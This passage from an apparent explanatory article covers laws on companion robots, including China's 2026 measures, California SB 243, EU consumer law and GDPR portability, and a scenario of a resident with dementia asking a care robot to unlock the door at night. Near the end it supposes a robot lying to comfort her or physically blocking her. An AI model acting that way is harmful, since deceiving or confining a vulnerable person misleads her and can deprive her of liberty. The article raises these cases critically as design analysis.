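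China's measures on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are aimed more directly at companionship. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users that they were talking to AI, remind them to take a break after two hours and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. Providers also had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact. The draft banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, which could have been a problem for a doll with a grandchild's persona, such as Hyodol. Makers need to check these points against the final text.

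California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and has extra duties towards children. The law has no special protection for people with dementia, who may believe a robot is human when a reasonable person would not.

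None of these rules was written mainly for robots, and their reach depends on how the robot behaves.

| Rule | A talking companion such as ElliQ | A wordless robot such as Lovot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerability | Covered, since the ban applies to AI in any form | Covered if it runs on AI |
| AI Act duties on emotion recognition | Covered if it infers emotions from the face or voice | Covered if it infers emotions from the face or voice |
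| China's rules, going by the draft | Probably covered, as a product that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally | Doubtful, because it behaves more like a pet |
| California's chatbot law | Probably covered, because it can keep up a relationship over many conversations | Not covered, because it has no language interface |

California's law excludes smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, which suggests that a companion with a body can count as a chatbot. The law also excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not cover most hotel concierge robots.

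### When the maker switches the robot off

None of these laws requires a company to keep a companion robot running. The children's robot Moxie depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied. When Embodied ran out of money in late 2024, families learned that the robot would soon stop working. The company later voluntarily released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from their own computers.

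EU consumer law requires sellers to supply the updates that keep a product working as promised for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. If the seller doesn't, the buyer may be entitled to a repair or a partial refund. But a bankrupt company may be unable to pay, and a refund does little to help someone who is grieving for the robot.

The GDPR's right to data portability lets a user keep some of the data a robot holds about her. She can ask for the personal data she provided in a common, machine-readable format and pass it to another company. European regulators interpret "data she provided" to include data the robot observed, such as when she spoke to it. The right applies only if the company processes the data automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract.

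The right to data portability doesn't cover what the company inferred about the user, such as a loneliness score, or the software that gives the robot its character. A new robot might therefore know her grandson's name but not sound like her old companion. Its maker also doesn't have to accept the file or build a robot that can use it. The file may contain private information about her daughter, whose rights the company must also respect. If the user has dementia, someone with legal authority has to make the request for her, preferably before the company shuts down its servers.

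A care home can use its contract to get some protections the law doesn't provide, such as six months' notice of any shutdown, a tested way to export residents' data and a basic mode that works offline. A robot that runs its model locally, as Respess and colleagues recommend for privacy, would also be more likely to keep working if its maker closed.

### "Unlock the door and take me home"

At three in the morning, a resident with dementia stands at the front door of her care home in a nightdress and asks the robot to unlock the door and take her home.

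If a resident asks a care robot to open a locked door at night so she can go home, an obedient robot would open it. People's requests usually deserve respect, and a robot that ignored residents would be intolerable. But her house may belong to someone else now, and the street outside is cold and dark. The staff who locked the door have also given the robot an instruction, so the robot needs more than a rule of obedience to decide whose instruction to follow.

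A robot built for comfort would try to settle her, and might play a favourite song or promise that they will go home tomorrow. The promise is a lie, and she may hold the robot to it or feel betrayed. Even honest comfort is risky, because she may have said "home" when she was in pain or needed the toilet, and nobody will find out about either if she goes back to bed after a song.

A robot that put safety first would keep the door shut and perhaps stand in front of it. Blocking her could make her fall, and it could also amount to detention. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that using a robot to confine an old person could be equivalent to imprisonment without trial. They accept that carers sometimes have to restrict people's liberty, but there are legal procedures for deciding when to do so. In England and Wales, a care home needs authorisation to deprive a resident of their liberty if they can't consent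 to the arrangements. If the woman at the door can make this decision for herself and nobody has lawful authority to keep her in, the staff should let her out, even if they would advise her to wait until morning.

Respess and colleagues describe a model that could combine these considerations. It classifies each option as obligatory, permissible or prohibited, based on who is acting, their intention, the action itself and its likely consequences. For the woman at the door, the designers could prohibit the robot from unlocking the door or physically blocking her, permit it to keep her company and require it to call a carer. Deciding this in advance is safer than leaving a language model to decide in the moment.

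The robot might then say, "I can't open this door, but I'm asking Maria to come. Does anything hurt?" It should say this only if Maria really is coming. While they wait, the robot can offer to walk with her along the corridor. The robot should not control the lock, because if it did, a speech error, a hacker or a persuasive visitor could open the door. The fire system must release the door whether or not the robot is working.

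| Situation | What the robot does | When a person comes |
|---|---|---|
| She asks once and seems calm | Answers truthfully, keeps her company and tells staff | Within a few minutes |
| She pulls at the handle, cries or keeps asking | Stays nearby without blocking her | At once |
| She has fallen, reports severe pain or has got outside | Raises the emergency alarm and gives her location | At once, with extra help if needed |
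| She says someone is keeping her there against her will | Tells the duty manager as well as the carer | At once, with a review of her legal position |
| The fire alarm sounds | Moves clear of the exit | At once, under the fire plan |

A person should come in every case, because checking takes little time. Suppose a visit takes a carer five minutes, and the staff consider a missed emergency as bad as 500 wasted minutes. The robot should then call a carer whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. Alarms triggered by distressed facial expressions could overwhelm a night carer, but clear requests to leave are much rarer. When a woman in a nightdress is at the front door, the chance of an emergency is well above 1%.

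If nobody answers within a minute or two, the robot should call someone else, and the home needs to decide beforehand who that is. When the carer arrives, she should find out what the woman wanted and write it down. If it was the toilet, the night staff can offer to take her there before she next reaches the door.
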